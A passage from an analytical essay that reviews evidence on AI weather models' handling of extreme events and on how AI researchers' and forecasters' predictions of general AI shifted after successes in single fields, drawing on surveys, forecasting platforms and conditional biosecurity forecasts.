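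ECMWF still runs its physical model alongside AIFS, and in 2026 it announced major upgrades to both together. Because AIFS takes so little computing power to run, its adoption alone doesn't show that meteorologists prefer it. Forecasters' own use is better evidence. DeepMind's tropical cyclone model, WeatherNext Cyclones, has sent live predictions to the US National Hurricane Center since June 2025. Its developers report in *Operational tropical cyclone forecasting with AI* that forecasters there "rapidly adopted" it, and that it predicts cyclone strength better than specialised regional models. That would remove one of the drawbacks that ECMWF's scientists listed in 2023.

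Published expert views of what was possible changed greatly between 2021 and 2025, although the Jülich and ECMWF texts come from different people. Schultz and colleagues gave no date for their prediction, so it can't be scored as AlQuraishi's prediction about proteins can. The fundamental breakthroughs they expected are also hard to identify. Pangu-Weather's designers adapted a type of network from computer vision, and GraphCast's designers used a type that had already worked well for simulating fluids. Ben Bouallègue and colleagues gave much of the credit to the large, free archives of weather data.

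### The physics in the training data

Schultz and colleagues asked about replacing data assimilation as well as the forecasting model, and AIFS does not replace data assimilation. ECMWF acknowledged in its newsletter that AIFS "still depends on traditional weather forecasting". ECMWF trained AIFS on ERA5 data for 1979 to 2022. ERA5 blends past observations with short-range forecasts from a 2016 version of the IFS, so where observations are sparse, much of the detail comes from the physical model. ECMWF then fine-tuned AIFS on starting states from the operational IFS, and each new AIFS forecast also begins from an IFS starting state.

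AIFS therefore learned from records that physical equations had already made complete and consistent, much as AlphaFold learned from decades of laboratory structures. Its success is good evidence that a network can learn to forecast from such records, but much weaker evidence that one could work out how the atmosphere behaves from scattered measurements. Researchers have begun building models that forecast directly from observations, which would be a closer test of the question Schultz and colleagues asked.

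### Storms stronger than any in training

A weather model can have a high average score and still fail on rare events, because rare events contribute little to the average. In *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?*, Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025) studied this with a controlled experiment. They created artificial *gray swans*, events that are physically possible but have never appeared in the record, by removing strong storms from the training data of FourCastNet, another learned weather model.

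They trained one version on all the data from 1979 to 2015. For the second, they removed every moment when the pressure anywhere in the tropics fell below 988 hectopascals (hPa), since lower central pressure means a stronger storm. This removed about a quarter of the data, including nearly all tropical cyclones of Category 3 and above. For the third, they removed the same amount of data at random but kept the strong storms. They trained each version five times from different random starting points and tested it on the 20 storms from 2018 to 2023 that reached Category 5, the highest category.

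Only the versions trained on strong storms forecast new ones fairly well, though too weak on average. For Hurricane Lee in 2023, nearly all of the 255 forecasts from each of the first and third versions reached Category 5 pressure, below 970 hPa. Every forecast from the version trained without strong storms had Lee weakening at first, and none went below 980 hPa. That version was as accurate as the others on ordinary weather and weaker storms, so its average scores did not reveal the failure.

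Two further versions gave more encouraging results. Sun and colleagues removed strong storms from the training data for only the North Atlantic or only the western Pacific, then tested each version in the ocean where its training data had none. Both versions forecast that the storms would intensify, often to Category 5, though less accurately than the version trained on all the data. Strong storms outside the tropics did not help in the same way. They also have very low pressure, but they draw their energy from a different process and have a different wind pattern. FourCastNet could apply what it had learned about strong tropical storms to a new ocean, but it could not extrapolate from weak storms to strong ones.

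The team also checked whether FourCastNet's forecasts obeyed a basic law of tropical cyclones, the balance between the inward pull of low pressure and the outward forces on the rotating air. The forecasts violated it within about 200 km of the storm's centre, even in the version trained on all the data. That version still forecast strong storms fairly well, so the missing balance can't by itself explain why the other version failed.

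Sun and colleagues tested one model on one kind of event. Later work, including *Predicting regional gray swans via translocation*, extended the question to rainfall. GraphCast predicted the unprecedented rain in Dubai in 2024 well, possibly because it had seen similar weather systems in other regions. *AI Models Still Lag Behind Traditional Numerical Models in Predicting Sudden-Turning Typhoons* (2025) found that Pangu-Weather predicted cyclone tracks from 2020 to 2024 better than physical models overall, but did worse than them on the rarer storms that turned suddenly.

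### The dispute over record-breaking weather

Zhang, Fischer and colleagues published a much broader test in April 2026, in *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*. For each grid point and calendar month, they found the hottest, coldest and windiest values from 1979 to 2017, then collected every value from 2018 and 2020 that broke one of these records. 2020 alone had 162,751 heat records, 32,991 cold records and 53,345 wind records, though one heatwave could break records at many neighbouring points.

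GraphCast and the other learned models mostly beat HRES over the whole year, but HRES was better at forecasting record heat, cold and wind at nearly all lead times. The learned models underestimated both the number of records and how extreme they were, and their errors grew almost in proportion to the margin by which a record was broken. Zhang and colleagues inferred that the models behaved as if they had a soft cap near the most extreme value in their training data. In KIT's *Press Release 040/2026* (2026), team member Sebastian Engelke said that physics-based models "remain indispensable" for the most extreme events.

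Several groups have since disputed what this test measured. The learned models in it were trained to forecast an average. Suppose tomorrow's temperature is equally likely to be 38 °C or 42 °C, and the local record is 41 °C. The correct average is 40 °C, so even a perfect forecast of the average is two degrees too low whenever the record falls. Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the record*, point out that the shortfall grows with the size of the record, so the pattern in the April study would appear even if a model had no trouble with unfamiliar weather.

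The choice of cases also affects the result. A test that uses only days when a record was broken never penalises false alarms, so it favours a model that forecasts extremes too often. Zhang and colleagues therefore ran a second comparison on cases in which the forecast itself exceeded the record, and HRES again did better. *Can We Trust Evaluations of AI Weather Forecasts for Extremes?* (Biegert, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), which Zhang co-wrote, later found that the ranking depended on the score. HRES tended to do better when only observed records counted, while learned models generally did better on scores that also counted false alarms. The learned models' errors were mostly missed records, and those of HRES were mostly false alarms. No neutral score settles the ranking. One of the scores that favoured learned models can penalise a false alarm three times as heavily as a similar miss,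 but a city deciding whether to open cooling centres might well want misses penalised more heavily.

Ensembles avoid part of the problem, because both kinds of model then forecast a range of outcomes. *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models* (Wessel, Spuler and colleagues, 2026) compared two learned ensembles with ECMWF's physical one on the heat of 2022. Depending on the lead time, 39% to 45% of heat records were hotter than every member of the physical ensemble, compared with 9% to 17% for Google's WeatherNext 2. A standard statistical correction reduced the physical ensemble's figure to 9% to 16%, so many of its misses came from a bias that meteorologists already know how to reduce. The learned ensembles still forecast the probability of a record more accurately. Three days ahead, WeatherNext 2's error in that probability was 24% lower than the uncorrected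 physical ensemble's, while the correction lowered the physical ensemble's error by only 14%. Tests against weather stations confirmed the overall result.

Van Velthoven and colleagues raised the threshold in steps beyond the old records. Four learned ensembles beat ECMWF's physical ensemble on heat and cold at almost every step and lead time. Their advantage on heat grew with the size of the record, while their advantage on wind shrank. The advantage on heat grew partly because the physical ensemble forecast too many very large records. Wessel and colleagues had found that it forecast too few records, but they judged forecasts against a different dataset. Van Velthoven and colleagues showed, using older single forecasts, that changing this dataset alone can reverse a ranking.

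By October 2026, the claim that learned models fail on record heat no longer held for the newest systems. Zhang and colleagues had expected ensembles to share the problem because they learn from the same historical data, but this has not happened for heat and cold. The evidence on tropical cyclones has also improved. *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* (2026) tested three learned ensembles on 178 cyclones and found that the two in operational form beat ECMWF's ensemble by more near cyclones than they did globally.

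These results don't overturn the experiment on unseen storms. Its versions of FourCastNet differed only in their training data, so a tendency toward average forecasts can't explain why one failed where the others succeeded. The record tests may also be easier than they sound. A temperature that breaks a June record in London could be ordinary in Madrid, and a model trained on Madrid's weather may forecast it well, just as FourCastNet partly coped with strong storms in a new ocean. None of the record studies removed a whole class of weather from the training data.

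### Did anyone draw a conclusion about general AI?

Meteorologists drew conclusions about forecasting and, less often, about machine learning as a method. None of the studies and announcements described above contains a forecast about AGI. Lam and colleagues made one of the broader positive claims, that GraphCast helps "realize the promise of machine learning for modeling complex dynamical systems". They were claiming that the method will spread to other scientific problems. In a post on the rise of machine learning, ECMWF contrasted ChatGPT with weather models, which it called "a quieter revolution" in the background.

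Researchers came closest to a conclusion about AI in general when discussing the models' failures. In a 2025 essay for SIAM News, Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues connected their storm experiment with "philosophical questions about AI's aptitude to actually learn and understand". They expected the result to apply to other weather models and other extremes, but did not extend it to language models. Zhang and colleagues did mention language models, along with image classifiers and protein models, as examples of neural networks that perform poorly outside their training data. The weather results would have added to the evidence for a common weakness if they had held up, but later results on heat and cold make them a poor example of it.

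Successes in other fields influenced what meteorologists tried. Schultz and colleagues attributed the renewed interest in deep learning for weather to its successes in image recognition, speech recognition, robotics and strategy games. None of those successes involved the atmosphere, but they were a good reason to try the method on weather, because the field had four decades of consistent data and a way to score every forecast.

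## Have AI researchers' forecasts moved after successes in single fields?

Protein scientists and meteorologists seldom volunteered a view about general AI, but AI Impacts has surveyed AI researchers about it several times since 2016, using nearly the same questions. AI had famous successes in single fields over those years, so the surveys can serve as a rough natural experiment. If researchers treat such a success as evidence about general AI, their forecast date for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) should move closer after one.

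AI researchers' median forecast stayed at about 2060 between 2016 and 2022. In those years, DeepMind's AlphaZero taught itself to play chess and Go far better than any person, and AlphaFold 2 reached laboratory accuracy on many proteins. Over the next fourteen months, OpenAI released ChatGPT and GPT-4, and the median moved 13 years earlier. Forecasts seem to have responded to general-purpose models and little else, but several things other than the kind of AI system could have produced this pattern.

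### The five surveys

AI Impacts ran four of the surveys. A separate team led by the political scientist Baobao Zhang ran the one in 2019.

| Survey | When researchers answered | Whose authors received invitations | Answers analysed | Year with a 50% chance of HLMI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | May–June 2016 | Two machine learning conferences, NeurIPS and ICML | 352 | 2061 |
| 2019 | September 2019–March 2020 | NeurIPS and ICML | 296 | 2060 (easier definition) |
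| 2022 | June–August 2022 | NeurIPS and ICML | 738 | 2059 or 2060 |
| 2023 | October 2023 | Six AI venues | 2,778 | 2047 |
| 2024 | December 2024 | Six AI venues | 1,580 | 2042 |

*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reports that 21% of the 1,634 authors contacted for the 2016 survey replied, and that together they gave HLMI a 50% chance of arriving within 45 years. AI Impacts reused almost all of the questions in 2022, according to its *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022), and again in the later rounds. It published the newest results in September 2026 as *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. Portfolio reports that 2,052 people answered that round, and that AI Impacts then removed those it had invited by mistake.

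Differences of a year or two between survey rounds are too small to show a change in opinion. *Forecasting AI Progress* explains that the 2016 survey's date is 2061 by AI Impacts' method of averaging, but 2058 by a different method that Zhang's team applied to the same answers. Published accounts of the 2022 survey also differ by a year. Portfolio gives 2059, while *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review from the research organization RAND, reports a 13-year shift, which implies 2060.

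The 2019 survey fits least well into the series. Zhang's team asked most respondents about machines that could do over 90% of economically relevant tasks better than the median person paid to do them. This is an easier standard than the 2016 one of doing every task better and more cheaply, so respondents should have named an earlier year if researchers' views had not changed, but they named almost the same year. Either their expectations had become slightly more cautious, or they had paid little attention to the definition.

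### Which successes fall between the surveys

AlphaGo, DeepMind's first champion Go program, beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players, in March 2016. The first survey opened about seven weeks later, on 3 May, so its respondents could already have taken the result into account. This limits what the surveys can show about the win's effect on forecasts.

Earlier surveys don't supply a good baseline either. *Forecasting Transformative AI* (Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee, 2019) summarizes a 2012 survey by the philosophers Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom, in which 170 respondents gave a median of 2040. That date may be earlier than the one from 2016 because over 40% of the 2012 respondents came from groups connected with AGI conferences, where people tend to expect AGI sooner. This is a simpler explanation than AI researchers becoming more sceptical in the years that included AlphaGo's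 victory.

AlphaZero (December 2017) and AlphaFold 2 (late 2020) appeared between the 2016 and 2022 surveys. The forecast date for HLMI moved only from 2061 to 2060, so it was 45 years away in the first survey and 38 in the second. This doesn't show that researchers ignored the two successes. People should change the year they forecast only if events surprise them, and AI researchers may have expected successes of roughly this size.

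Disappointments may also have offset successes. In 2018, Gruetzemacher and colleagues asked researchers how likely it was that fully self-driving cars would be available by the end of 2021. They chose the question because they thought this was plausible, but no car could drive itself everywhere by then. A researcher impressed by AlphaFold 2 and disappointed by self-driving cars might have kept the same date for HLMI.

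The survey dates alone can't show how much of the 13-year shift after 2022 came from general-purpose models and how much from single-field successes. ChatGPT appeared in November 2022 and GPT-4 in March 2023, but DeepMind also released its GraphCast results in December 2022. GraphCast probably explains little of the shift, because it received much less attention. The next interval, in which the median moved another five years, also included both kinds of events. Language models improved, but AlphaFold 3 was also released, and the Nobel Prize for AlphaFold 2 came two months before the December 2024 survey.

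That survey predates the mathematics results of 2026. The small Cybernews poll of October 2026 gives some idea of more recent opinion. According to Playtech, 24.3% of respondents expected AGI within two years, not counting those who thought it already existed, and 52.4% thought AGI would require a fundamental breakthrough. The poll used a looser definition than HLMI and a different sample, so its results can't be compared directly with those of the earlier surveys.

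### The people who answered twice

The 2019 team wrote again to all 352 of the 2016 respondents to see whether individuals had changed their minds. Of the 84 who replied, the team could match 49 to their earlier answers. It asked each of them the HLMI question in the same form as before.

The panel's date for a 50% chance of HLMI moved from 2062 to 2076. The change was not statistically significant, and with only 49 people it could easily be due to chance. It is therefore poor evidence that these researchers became more cautious. It also doesn't support the idea that the successes of 2016 to 2019, including AlphaZero, made them expect HLMI sooner.

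The panel's more serious limitation is that it finished by March 2020, before GPT-3 (OpenAI's large language model of that year) and AlphaFold 2. It contains no evidence about how individual researchers responded to either one, or to ChatGPT.

### Other explanations for the shift after 2022

One possibility is that a different kind of researcher answered in 2023, when AI Impacts added four venues to the original two and the number of respondents nearly quadrupled. Forecasts can vary by venue. When Gruetzemacher and colleagues surveyed people at three conferences in 2018, those at a joint meeting on human-level AI gave significantly earlier dates on every forecast.

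However, the four venues that AI Impacts added were large and mainstream, and some evidence suggests that their authors were no more optimistic than the rest. Gruetzemacher and colleagues report that the computer scientist Toby Walsh had earlier surveyed authors from two of the four, the conferences AAAI and IJCAI, and got a median of 2065, later than AI Impacts' figure for NeurIPS and ICML. AI Impacts' median also moved five years closer between 2023 and 2024, when the venues stayed the same. The change of venues is therefore unlikely to explain most of the shift.

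A change in the share of respondents with first degrees from Asia could still have moved the median forecast by itself from one round to the next. In the 2019 survey, these researchers expected human-level AI in 49% fewer years than researchers with first degrees from North America did. AI Impacts' *FAQ* notes a difference in the same direction in 2023, when researchers with first degrees from Asia were also less likely than average to respond.

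AI Impacts kept the wording of the question nearly constant, so wording can't explain the shift. But in 2023 the gap between respondents who named years and those who gave probabilities was 17 years, which is larger than the shift that people attribute to ChatGPT and GPT-4. The two wordings also produced different answers in 2019, when researchers who named years gave waits 57% shorter than those who gave probabilities. Researchers do not seem to hold firm views about when HLMI will arrive, and vivid news might influence them as easily as a change of wording does.

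That makes publicity a plausible explanation. Walsh's survey included a third group, people who had read an online article about Libratus, a program that beat professional poker players. Their median forecast for HLMI was 2039, more than twenty years earlier than the experts'. The article may have brought their dates forward, but these readers were not experts, and people who click on an article about a poker program and then fill in a survey may already have expected rapid progress.

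GPT-3 is the hardest case to explain if researchers' forecasts respond to generality. OpenAI announced it in May 2020, and it could translate, answer questions and write simple code without retraining for each task. AI researchers had two years to consider it before the 2022 survey, yet the median forecast hardly changed. ChatGPT ran on a refined descendant of GPT-3, so if generality alone had changed their minds, some of the change should have appeared in that survey. GPT-3 may have been too unreliable to impress them, and GPT-4 was much better. Or they may have needed to see hundreds of millions of people using a chatbot. The surveys can't separate these explanations, because the better models and the publicity came at almost the same time.

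If the publicity had merely inflated expectations, though, later progress should have fallen short of them. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts by several groups, and his own, with 18 months of actual progress. AI experts did better than superforecasters but still underestimated progress. These were shorter-term predictions, so the result can't show that 2042 is a good date for HLMI, but it does make it less likely that publicity had simply inflated researchers' expectations.

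### Single tasks, occupations and general AI

The surveys also ask about specific tasks, such as writing a bestselling novel or assembling a Lego set. Comparing these answers with the HLMI dates shows whether researchers who become more optimistic about one task become more optimistic about all of them.

In 2016, respondents gave AI a 50% chance of writing a New York Times bestseller by 2059, and in 2019 respondents gave it the same chance by 2034. The 2019 team suggests that new language models may explain this change. Researchers also brought forward their dates for Lego assembly and for composing a Top 40 song. The date for general AI, however, went from 2058 to 2060 (by the 2019 team's method of averaging). AI Impacts cautions that the 2019 team changed many of the questions, so part of the change in dates may come from the wording, but 25 years is a large difference for wording to explain.

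These answers can be consistent. HLMI requires machines to do every task, so it arrives only when they can do the last one:

T(HLMI) = max(T₁, T₂, …, Tₙ)

Each T on the right is the date at which machines can do one task better and more cheaply than people. Moving one of these dates earlier changes the maximum only if that task had the latest date. A researcher could therefore be astonished by progress in writing but keep the same date for HLMI because of a slower task, such as plumbing or surgery. Grace and colleagues report a similar spread in the 2023 survey, with at least a 50% chance by 2028 that AI could build a payment processing site from scratch or write a song indistinguishable from a popular musician's new work, while the date for HLMI was still 2047.

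It is less clear that respondents reasoned this way. In 2016, they expected AI to write a bestseller at about the same time as HLMI, so it should have been among the last tasks AI learned to do. Moving that forecast 25 years earlier should have changed their HLMI forecast too, unless they thought several other tasks would still take until the original bestseller date.

The forecasts for HLMI and for the full automation of labour are decades apart, which raises more doubts about them. Respondents were asked only when such machines *could be built*, so the gap should not reflect the time needed for economic deployment, which Sarma and colleagues describe as a requirement for full automation alongside capability.

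Still, both forecasts shortened by a little over a third after 2022. The wait for HLMI fell from 38 years to 24, and the wait for full automation fell from 142 years to 93. A change in speed shortens every wait by the same proportion, so researchers would have made cuts like these if they had concluded that AI in general was progressing about one and a half times as fast as they had thought. There would be no reason for the two cuts to match if researchers had only added writing and conversation to the list of things machines can do.

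The earlier interval shows no such pattern. Between 2016 and 2022, the forecast wait for HLMI fell from 45 years to 38, while the wait for full automation rose from 122 years to 142. Forecasts a century ahead are noisy, and the matching cuts in the later interval could be a coincidence. But the two intervals are consistent with the view that AlphaZero and AlphaFold 2 did not change researchers' estimate of the overall speed of progress, and that something in 2022 and 2023 did.

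### Many narrow systems or one broad one

AI Impacts' definition of HLMI doesn't specify whether one machine must do every task or whether thousands of specialised machines could share the work. In principle, then, enough specialised systems like AlphaFold would amount to HLMI. Gruetzemacher and colleagues separated the two possibilities in their 2018 survey, which 164 people completed. They asked when AI systems would *collectively* be able to do a given share of the tasks people are paid for, at the level of a typical person, and when a single *broadly capable* system would be able to do the same.

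For 90% of tasks, the median answer was 25 years for the collection of systems and 32.5 years for the single system. For 99% of tasks, it was 50 years for both. These researchers therefore expected a general system to arrive soon after the specialised ones, or at the same time. If they were right, success in one field after another would be a reasonable sign that a general system was coming.

Another possible explanation for the small gap is that Gruetzemacher and colleagues put the two questions about each percentage on the same page, and people may give similar answers to similar questions they see side by side. Some respondents also seem to have been confused by the distinction between a single system and a collection. A single system that can do 90% of tasks would also count as a collection, so the date for the collection can't logically be later. Yet the average answers put the collection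 at 65 years and the single system at 61. A few extreme answers can distort an average, so the medians are the better guide, but the survey is still weak evidence about this distinction because people found it hard to apply.

### Hanson's question about subfields

Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, thought that researchers were answering the wrong question. Few of them study AI as a whole and nobody has experience of the future, but they do know how much their own specialty has achieved. From 2012, he asked AI researchers with about twenty years' experience what share of the distance to human-level ability their subfield had covered in that time.

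The researchers typically said their subfield had covered 5% to 10% of the distance in 20 years, and most had noticed no acceleration. At that pace, the full distance would take 400 years at 5% or 200 years at 10%. In the same year, Müller and Bostrom's respondents gave a median of 2040 when asked about general AI directly. The subfield sample was small and informal, but the disagreement is too large for sampling alone to explain.

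Under Hanson's method, a breakthrough in protein structure prediction would raise one subfield's figure, perhaps to 100%, and leave the others unchanged. Since human-level AI needs all the subfields, the slowest ones would determine when it arrives. This is the same reasoning as the maximum above, applied to progress that researchers have already seen.

The method relies on two assumptions that have held up badly. One is that progress will continue at about its past pace. In 2012, the year Hanson began asking, a deep neural network won the leading image recognition contest by a wide margin, and the methods of the previous twenty years soon became obsolete in one subfield after another. Even experts can miss such a change in their own subfield, as AlQuraishi did with protein structure prediction.

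The other assumption is that subfields advance separately. In 2012, translation, summarizing and question answering had their own specialists and methods, so an advance in one helped the others little. Large language models improved all three at once. Researchers in each subfield would have seen sudden progress that came from outside it, and adding up their separate estimates would have missed the common cause. For robotics, where language models have helped less, Hanson's question may still be a useful check on optimistic dates.

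## How have forecasters responded to successes in single fields?

AI Impacts' surveys come a year or more apart, so respondents have always had many events to react to at once. Forecasters often react in public within days, and forecasting sites keep dated records of predictions, which makes it easier to look for the effect of a single result.

### The reaction to AlphaFold 2

DeepMind announced AlphaFold 2's results on 30 November 2020. The same day, adamShimi (2020), in *[Linkpost] AlphaFold*, shared the news on LessWrong, a discussion site popular with people who worry about risks from AI. adamShimi called AlphaFold 2 a useful advance "that doesn't really improve capabilities", and therefore good news even for people with those worries, but thought GPT-3 had directly increased the danger from AI.

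Two commenters thought AlphaFold 2 might mean that advanced AI would arrive sooner. One, dxu, counted it as evidence of an earlier arrival, like AlphaGo and AlphaZero, but did not say how much earlier. James_Miller expected it to draw money and talent into AI research, which would speed up general AI. His argument could be right even if AlphaFold 2 was not evidence about general AI, because it only requires investors to be impressed. In reply, adamShimi said that this is true of any advance in AI.

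Most of the other comments were about biology. The user johnswentworth predicted little change in biology or medicine. He argued that researchers mainly want to know which reactions a protein takes part in and how fast they run, and that its shape reveals little about either. Another user, chemslug, answered that structures help chemists design molecules that bind to a protein. Nobody in the thread gave a date or a probability for AGI, so readers can't tell from it how far opinions moved, only the direction for a few people.

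The median Metaculus forecast for the arrival of weakly general AI was about 2032 in November 2020. Ten weeks after the AlphaFold 2 announcement, it was 2036, with a 50% chance that the true date would fall between 2029 and 2059, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Metaculus Monday 2/8/21* (2021). By October 2021 the median had reached 2047, 15 years later than in November 2020.

AlphaFold 2 probably had little influence, because it can't attempt any of the tests that the question requires one system to pass. It's unlikely to have made anyone more pessimistic. The date also shifts when new people with different views join the site.

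The direction reversed in 2022, and by that spring the date was back at 2036, after several laboratories had published large new language and image models. The number of forecasters on the question grew by a quarter in a month, so newcomers may account for part of the change. Metaculus also has a harder question on general AI, which requires a robot that can assemble a car from instructions. The Decoder's *Forecasting community Metaculus predicts human-like AI by 2026* reported in 2023 that the date for this question had moved from mid-2057 to October 2031 within a year. In AI Impacts' surveys, the large change also came with general-purpose models.

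Forecasters changed their forecasts much faster when the question was about the field itself. Astral Codex Ten reports that the Metaculus forecast that a Go program would beat a professional player rose from 30% to 90% after AlphaGo beat Fan Hui, a mid-ranking professional. The forecast stayed below 100% only because people disagreed about whether the match was official enough to count.

Even within one field, forecasters could infer too much from a success. AlphaFold 2's scores were good evidence of what DeepMind could do, but not of what it would choose to do next. In December 2021 Metaculus asked whether a company belonging to Alphabet, the parent of Google and DeepMind, would win the general category at CASP15, the next protein structure contest. Forecasters settled on 90%, according to Metaculus' *Will an Alphabet company win the general category for protein structure prediction* (2021),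 but no Alphabet company won. One forecaster had given only 40% in an essay for Metaculus. The essay assumed that an Alphabet entry would probably win, but doubted that Alphabet would enter, since it already had its publicity and had just founded a drug discovery company.

### A tournament and a monthly panel

In the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), 80 superforecasters and 89 experts spent four months predicting long-run dangers, including those from AI. The organisers rewarded both accurate forecasts and written arguments that made other people's forecasts more accurate. Forecasting closed on 31 October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

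Debate did not bring the experts' forecasts closer together. *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* reports the standard deviation of participants' dates for advanced AI, a measure of their spread. Over the tournament, it fell by 38% among superforecasters and rose by 35% among experts. On a second question, when the philosopher Nick Bostrom will affirm that AGI exists, it fell by 42% among superforecasters and roughly tripled among experts. A few extreme dates can inflate a standard deviation, but participants still disagreed widely after months of reading one another's arguments, so they are unlikely to all interpret a single success the same way.

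The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that experts and superforecasters both underestimated progress on MATH (competition mathematics), MMLU (multiple-choice questions from many academic subjects) and QuALITY (questions about long texts).

LEAP, the Institute's monthly panel, has repeated the pattern. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) puts its size at 339 experts. In late 2025 the panel forecast the best score on LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), a set of difficult programming problems. The median expert expected 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. Shortly after the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33%. A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's post pointed out that the set had only 15 problems, which makes the jump less dramatic. GPT-5.2 had solved five, and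 earlier models had already solved three between them.

LEAP came closest to asking directly about successes in single fields in its second wave, on AI in scientific discovery. The median expert expected AI to score 75% by 2030 on the three easier tiers of FrontierMath, a benchmark of problems that might take a doctoral student several days. This now looks far too low, because QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (September 2026) reports a score of 97.6% on the fourth and hardest tier.

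The median expert also gave a 60% chance that AI will solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040. Mathematicians have solved one of these seven famous problems so far. A quarter of the experts put the chance above 81%, and another quarter put it below 30%. They were as divided about medicine. The most optimistic quarter expected drugs discovered with recent AI methods to bring in most of the 2040 sales revenue from newly approved drugs in the United States, while the least optimistic quarter expected less than 10%. Across all the questions that let panelists express uncertainty, Murphy and colleagues attribute about half of the total variation to disagreement between experts and half to each expert's own uncertainty.

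The panel's later forecast for AGI was more cautious than its Millennium Prize forecast. In spring 2026, the median expert gave an 80% chance that most panelists will agree before 2100 that AGI exists. Assuming they do, the median expert gave a 25% chance that it will happen by 2039 and a 50% chance by 2050. Multiplying 80% by 25% gives about a 20% chance of AGI by 2039, compared with 60% for a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040. The comparison is rough, since it combines medians from two surveys and "substantially assist" is a lenient standard. But the gap is wide enough to suggest that many panelists expect AI to make a historic contribution to mathematics well before it can do most professional work.

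If so, a major result in mathematics should change their forecast dates for AGI only a little. Repeatedly underestimating AI's results on single tests might justify a larger change, but these tests all use tasks with checkable answers, and developers work hard to raise their scores on them. Forecasters could therefore underestimate progress on tests and still be roughly right about when AGI will arrive.

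### The same people, nine months apart

In summer 2025 and again in April and May 2026, LEAP asked panelists to predict how much AI will affect society by 2040 on statistician Nate Silver's Technological Richter Scale. Credit cards are at level 7 ("technology of the decade"), electricity is at 8 (the century), agriculture is at 9 (the millennium) and the rise of humans is at the top level, 10 (the epoch). Each panelist divided 100% among the levels, which gives an expected level for each person.

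The Forecasting Research Institute found that, among the 264 experts and superforecasters who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. The public's average barely rose, from 7.18 to 7.25. Most individuals (74%) stayed within one point of their first answer, while 15% became more impressed, raising their answer by more than a point, and 11% became less impressed, lowering theirs by more than a point.

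The level forecasters considered most likely changed more visibly. Superforecasters most often chose "technology of the decade" in 2025 and "technology of the century" in 2026. The share of experts who considered the century level most likely grew from 38% to 53%.

These are true updates, but their cause is unclear. During the nine months, AI achieved results in several fields, and general-purpose models also improved. The question also concerns AI's effect on society, which could be very large without AGI if separate systems transformed medicine, energy and transport. After a success in one field, someone might raise their answer because they expect more such successes, without changing their date for AGI.

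Another of LEAP's questions drew public criticism. It described slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by 2030 and asked what percentage of panelists will say in 2030 that each description fits best. Murphy and colleagues first presented the average answers as probabilities, with 23% for rapid progress and 28% for slow. Critics pointed out that the answers were predicted shares of a vote, not probabilities. For example, a forecaster might see a 51% chance of progress so fast that every panelist will choose "rapid", and a 49% chance that AI stalls and no panelist will choose it. Her single best guess for the "rapid" share is then 100%, although she thinks the two outcomes are almost equally likely. The Institute corrected the wording of its report in December 2025.

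Critics also objected that the slow scenario was already ambitious. It included AI that could do about half of the freelance programming jobs that take a person eight hours, and household robots that could make coffee. People who expected less progress still had to choose it as the nearest match. One of the researchers replied that the phrase "best matching" covers such cases, and that the panel asks many other questions.

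The slow scenario combined many abilities, including robotics and programming, and it assumed that scientific breakthroughs would come almost entirely from laboratories run by people. A striking success in one science would make that assumption false without affecting the parts about robotics and programming. Panelists would then have to decide how much weight to give one field when judging the whole scenario, and each could decide differently.

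### Conditional forecasts about virology

A conditional forecast can measure how much weight someone gives to a success before it happens. The forecaster states the probability of an outcome E, P(E), and then the probability of E assuming that a success A has happened, P(E | A). The forecaster has the same information for both answers, so other news can't explain the difference between them.

The clearest example is the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*. The Institute asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 top generalist forecasters to estimate the annual risk in 2028 of a human-caused epidemic, accidental or deliberate, that kills more than 100,000 people. It then asked them to estimate the risk again, assuming, one at a time, that language models had reached each of 13 levels of ability.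 One level was matching the best of several teams of expert virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, which asks how to fix laboratory experiments that have gone wrong. The median expert put the risk at 0.3% initially and at 1.5% if AI matched that team. The generalist forecasters gave similar answers.

The two numbers also imply something about how likely the experts thought the success was. By the rules of probability,

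P(E) = P(A) × P(E | A) + P(not A) × P(E | not A)

The last term can't be negative, so P(A) can be at most 0.3 / 1.5, or 20%. This limit need not hold exactly for group medians, but it fits the responses, since most people expected AI to match the virologists only after 2030. OpenAI's o3, a general-purpose model, had matched them by April 2025. A respondent who stood by both answers should then have raised her estimate of the risk about fivefold.

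The fivefold rise may not be due to virology skill alone. Respondents who expect a success after 2030 and are told to imagine it in early 2026 may also conclude that AI in general is advancing faster than they thought. Part of the added risk could then come from other abilities, such as planning or evading safeguards. This wider inference belongs in an estimate of how much a success reveals about AI. But a government that attributes the whole rise to virology skill could overestimate how much restricting that skill would help.

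Estimates of very small probabilities are also unreliable. In 2023 the Institute reported that people put the risk of human extinction by 2100 at 5% when it asked for a percentage, and at 1 in 15 million when it asked for odds and gave examples such as being struck by lightning. The biosecurity study used the same scale for both answers, so the fivefold ratio between them is probably more trustworthy than either number.

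It is hard to know whether forecasters will do what they said they would. The Institute planned to ask the same experts again, according to a TIME magazine report carried by Wish Pittsburgh. A later study by some of its researchers gives indirect evidence. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues surveyed 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists after August 2025, when o3 had already matched the virologists. The median estimate of the risk in 2028 was still 0.3%, even though this study also counted outbreaks that cause a trillion dollars of damage.

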